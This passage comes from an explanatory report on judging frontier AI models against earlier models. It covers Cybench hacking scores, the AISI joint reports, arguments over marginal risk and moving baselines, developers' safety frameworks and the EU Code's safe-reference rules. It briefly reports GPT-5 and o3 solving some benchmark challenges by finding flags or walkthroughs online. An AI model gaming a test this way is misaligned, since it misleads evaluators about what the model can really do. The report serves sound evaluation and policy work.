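The set-ups behind these scores differed, so small gaps between the scores mean little, but differences in set-up can't explain a rise from about a third to 100% in 16 months. Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative about leading models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100% on it, but on UK AISI's simulated network, Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average, while Mythos Preview sometimes completed them all.

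Some of the rise may not reflect hacking skill, because people have posted solutions to the challenges online. In transcripts of Cybench attempts, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough on the internet, and one case for OpenAI's o3. It found none for GPT-4o or the Claude 3.5 Sonnet models, which is mildly reassuring about the 2024 scores, but it did not list o1 among the models with no such cases.

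CAISI now lists Cybench as a "historical" benchmark but still includes its results in the common scale. These results link models from 2024 and 2025 to later ones because some models were tested on both Cybench and harder benchmarks. If a model solves every Cybench challenge, however, its score sets only a lower limit on its capability.

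## Using a relative result when no threshold is set

Neither 2024 report named a level of capability at which anyone had to act, so readers had to work out for themselves what a lead or a tie meant for release. A tie invites this argument:

1. The new model is no more capable than models people already use.
2. Those models have caused no known serious harm.
3. Releasing the new model therefore adds little risk.

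This argument is sometimes right, but it depends on conditions that the scores can't establish. US AISI and UK AISI did not make it, though it would be easy to make for o1, which scored no higher than the best reference model in any of the headline tests of software, machine learning and reasoning.

### What the argument takes for granted

A tie supports the first premise only if the tests brought out both models' abilities about equally well and included enough tasks to detect a difference that matters. o1 made errors in calling tools, which may have hidden some of its ability, and UK AISI's 13 apprentice-level challenges may be too few to detect such a difference.

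The tests also have to cover the ways people could misuse the model. US AISI and UK AISI list nine areas of hacking skill in the December report. UK AISI left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and knowledge of critical infrastructure, and hardly tested malicious code. It could not draw strong conclusions about planning and carrying out long attacks. US AISI named further gaps, including attacks on flaws that are already public and ways of evading defences. The report's hacking scores would have been the same even if o1 had been far better than earlier models at writing phishing emails.

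Harm takes time to appear, and the reference models with the highest Cybench scores had been public for the shortest time:

| Reference model | Days in public use before o1's release | Cybench, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| June Sonnet | 168 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o (August version) | 121 | 27.5% |
| o1-preview | 84 | 35% |
| Upgraded Sonnet | 44 | 35% |

Suppose a model causes a serious incident once every two years on average, at random times. The chance of seeing no incident is 94% over 44 days and 79% over 168 days, so a clean record of either length is very weak evidence against such a risk. It is better evidence against frequent harm. If incidents happened once a month on average, the chance of 168 days without one would be under 0.5%. These figures also assume that someone would notice each incident and trace it to the model.

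A model's safety record depends on its safeguards, price and users as well as its capability. An equally capable model with weaker safeguards is more useful to an attacker. The December report includes no safeguard tests.

A new model with the same safeguards as an older one can still cause more harm by reaching more people. Suppose one user in a million gets dangerous medical advice from an older model with ten million users. If an equally safe new model attracts another ten million people who had never used AI, the expected number of cases rises from 10 to 20. If the older model's users switch to the new one, the number stays at 10.

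The conclusion also covers only added risk. A new model that helps attackers no more than an existing one may add little risk, but the existing model may already help them too much.

### Criticism of the November report

The November safeguard results can look alarming on their own but reassuring when compared with June Sonnet's. UK AISI's main attack succeeded less often against the new model than against June Sonnet, so on that comparison the new model looks no worse and perhaps better.

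The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, focused on how weak the safeguards still were. It pointed out that publicly available jailbreaks had defeated them in most cases. It argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled, and the company would delay later versions and invest more in safety. It wanted Congress to authorise US AISI formally so that the institute could continue testing and help develop standards.

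The group was right that a model can improve on its predecessor and still have poor safeguards. But it went beyond the results when it warned that upgraded Sonnet's skill with DNA and protein sequences could help people engineer harmful agents. US AISI had not tested whether it could. The comparison with product recalls also assumes a standard that products must meet, and the institutes had not set one.

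### A baseline that moves

Even if each new model is only slightly more capable than the best earlier one, the increases add up. The table shows four models in order of release, with their Cybench scores from the December report. The last two columns use the unpaired standard error and the sign test from the earlier comparison of o1 and upgraded Sonnet.

| Model | Challenges solved, of 40 | Score | Rise over the previous model | Unpaired standard error | Sign test, p |
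|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August) | 11 | 27.5% | – | – | – |
| o1-preview (September) | 14 | 35% | 7.5 points | 10.4 | 0.25 |
| Upgraded Sonnet (October) | 14 | 35% | 0 points | 10.7 | 1.00 |
| o1 (December) | 18 | 45% | 10 points | 11.0 | 0.13 |

No rise is larger than its standard error, and none passes the sign test. An evaluator who compared each model only with the one before it could have reported "no significant increase" three times in a row, even though the score rose by 17.5 points over the same four months.

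A direct comparison shows a change from GPT-4o to o1, which solved all 11 challenges that GPT-4o solved and seven more, giving a p-value of about 0.016. The comparison has to be paired, because the 17.5-point difference is only 1.6 times the unpaired standard error.

The choice of starting point affects the result. June Sonnet came out before this version of GPT-4o and solved 13 challenges, so capability did not rise steadily with each release. The rise from June Sonnet to o1 is 12.5 points, or five extra challenges (p ≈ 0.06). Evaluators should therefore choose the fixed reference before they see the scores.

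A government could also detect the rise with a cumulative limit. Suppose it reviews any model that scores more than 12 points above the best earlier one. None of the three later models would trigger a review. If it also reviews any model that scores more than 15 points above GPT-4o, o1 would trigger one.

The second rule is close to an absolute threshold, since it amounts to a Cybench score of 42.5%. However, evaluators would rerun GPT-4o each time, so the limit would adjust to changes in the test set-up but not to new releases. Someone would still have to justify the 15 points. Evaluators would also need harder tests once models solved every Cybench challenge.

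*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem in developers' safety policies. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. With a post-AI baseline, each new model may appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers name their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

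### The case for marginal risk

Despite this problem, marginal risk matters when deciding whether to release a model. If attackers already had tools as useful as o1, withholding it would have prevented little harm.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little data for estimating their probability. Comparisons can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Their policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, calls marginal risk a sensible approach in general but criticises using competitors' models as the baseline.

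*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about replacing an existing process with an AI system. Evaluators often can't check either one against correct answers, because outcomes take years to appear or cost too much to collect, but they can still compare the two.

When no threshold is set, a relative result is most useful if people have good reason to trust the old system. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Transport regulators can judge the existing system from long accident records, but AI evaluators in 2024 had no such records.

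The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that fixed baselines are clear and consistent but could hold back a developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

### The case against it

The post *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter *The Real AI*, argues that the idea of marginal risk lets each developer excuse itself by pointing to the others. Its example is a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding an equally careless laboratory elsewhere would not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

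Williams and colleagues note that people occasionally reason this way about biological research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may seem fairly low. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike most AI developers.

The post also argues that marginal risk is easy to manipulate, because a developer can make each increase look small by releasing smaller improvements more often. A limit on how fast a developer may add risk would prevent this, but the post's author had not seen anyone propose one. Such a limit would also have to cover the whole industry, because if ten companies each add one percentage point of risk in a month, the total rises by about ten points.

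The post originally estimated that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10% chance of being safe enough to prevent disaster. The chance of disaster then depends on the number of developers:

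| Developers | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds far less than a third of the total risk, because disaster is already likely without it. The post's author accepted the correction and added a footnote, but correctly replied that the original estimate is closer when the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 2.97% and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third.

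The counterexample corrects the arithmetic but strengthens the case against relying on marginal risk, because the third developer could truthfully report that it added less than three percentage points to the risk when the chance of disaster was 89%.

Williams and colleagues focus on a narrower practice, in which a company weakens its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, attackers would have to know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The company would also have to know how capable the rival model is and how well that model's safeguards work, which companies often struggle to establish even for their own models.

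If every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. The conditions are hard enough to meet that a rival's release rarely justifies weakening safeguards, although it may be a good reason to expect little benefit from withholding a model.

### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the developers reduced them. Each company chose its own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. By then, lawmakers had begun using the frameworks as a point of reference.

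Even these thresholds often include a comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the consensus threshold in biology as a model's ability to significantly help non-experts create biological threats, compared with other resources. Developers have to judge what counts as "significant" and whether the other resources include existing AI models. If they do, the threshold rises as models improve.

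Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models:

| Framework | How other models affect it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
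| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google DeepMind may adjust its security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
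| Amazon, February 2025 | Amazon considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The safeguards condition would stop OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but OpenAI could still come close.

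Anthropic's clause depended on its own models adding little risk. The company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since replaced this version of its policy.

Under Meta's definition, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would be "critical", because the attack could still happen with the other. A company could therefore avoid the threshold by releasing its model second. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the definition in practice.

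A threshold can determine what a developer does about an uncertain result. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called ASL-3, although it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that required them. An uncertain result in the 2024 joint reports had no such consequence.

### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules for judging one model by comparing it with another. Independent experts drafted the Code as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced it on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

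The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of this part of the Code, covers both thresholds and comparisons. Developers who sign must define measurable levels of risk based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation, and may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

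The Code also lets a developer use an earlier model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if:

- the earlier model was on the market before the Code's publication, or has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report to the EU's AI Office;
- the developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards; and
- there is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

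A new model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it does not materially raise the risk. Finally, there must be no good reason, such as a known difference between the models, to suspect a material increase in risk.

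Developers don't have to arrange independent external evaluation of a model that qualifies. The official text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also exempts them from publishing a summary of the model's safety report. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave the example of a company that trains large and small models together. If the company can show that the largest is safe, it may be able to rely on that for a smaller one with similar safeguards.

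These conditions address several weaknesses of the "no worse than existing models" argument. A developer has to consider safeguards and new kinds of harm as well as scores. It also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so a rival's closed model would be hard to use as the reference.

The exception for models on the market before the Code was published is the weak point, because such a model may never have had a full risk assessment. The main evidence for its safety could then be that nobody has found a problem.

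o1 came out before the Code, but it is a useful example. OpenAI could have proposed o1-preview as the reference, since it knew both models well. o1 scored ten points higher on Cybench, so for hacking it would have failed the benchmark condition unless OpenAI could show that the increase was minor and did not materially raise the risk. Noisy results wouldn't have helped, because the Code requires a wider safety margin when measurements are uncertain. In the 2024 reports, by contrast, noisy results made it easier to describe two models as being within the margin of error.

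The Code also partly addresses the moving-baseline problem. If a developer compares every new model with the same reference, small increases can't accumulate unnoticed. A new model can become the next reference only after a full risk assessment, which should make long chains of comparisons harder. If a reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or apply the full rules to the newer model.

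The Code exempts developers from its security requirements for any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. But the baseline rises as open-weight models improve, so more closed models qualify for the exemption.

### Writing an honest conclusion

Without a threshold, evaluators can still write a conclusion that makes the "no worse than existing models" argument harder to misuse. It should name the strongest reference model and a fixed earlier one, and state how strong the evidence is. It should also mention any known bias and the important uses that the test did not cover. A template could be:

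> On [test, number of tasks and attempts], [new model] solved [number], compared with [number] for [strongest earlier model tested] and [number] for [fixed earlier reference]. This is [weak, moderate or strong] evidence of [the change in ability], though [known bias] may have made the difference look [smaller or larger]. The test did not cover [important uses], so the result does not establish how much risk release would add.

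For o1 on Cybench, this becomes:

With ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges, an early version of o1 solved 18, upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14, and GPT-4o solved 11. This is moderate evidence that o1 is better at such challenges than the strongest earlier models tested. Faults in o1's use of tools may have made the difference look smaller than it is. The test did not cover social engineering or customising malware, so the result does not establish how much risk release would add.

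The December report's summary compares o1 only with the best reference model. A decision-maker reading the longer version also learns that the improvement since August was larger than the latest step and that the test may have understated o1's lead. If the institutes had set a threshold, they could have replaced the last clause with a statement of whether o1 had reached it and what would happen next.
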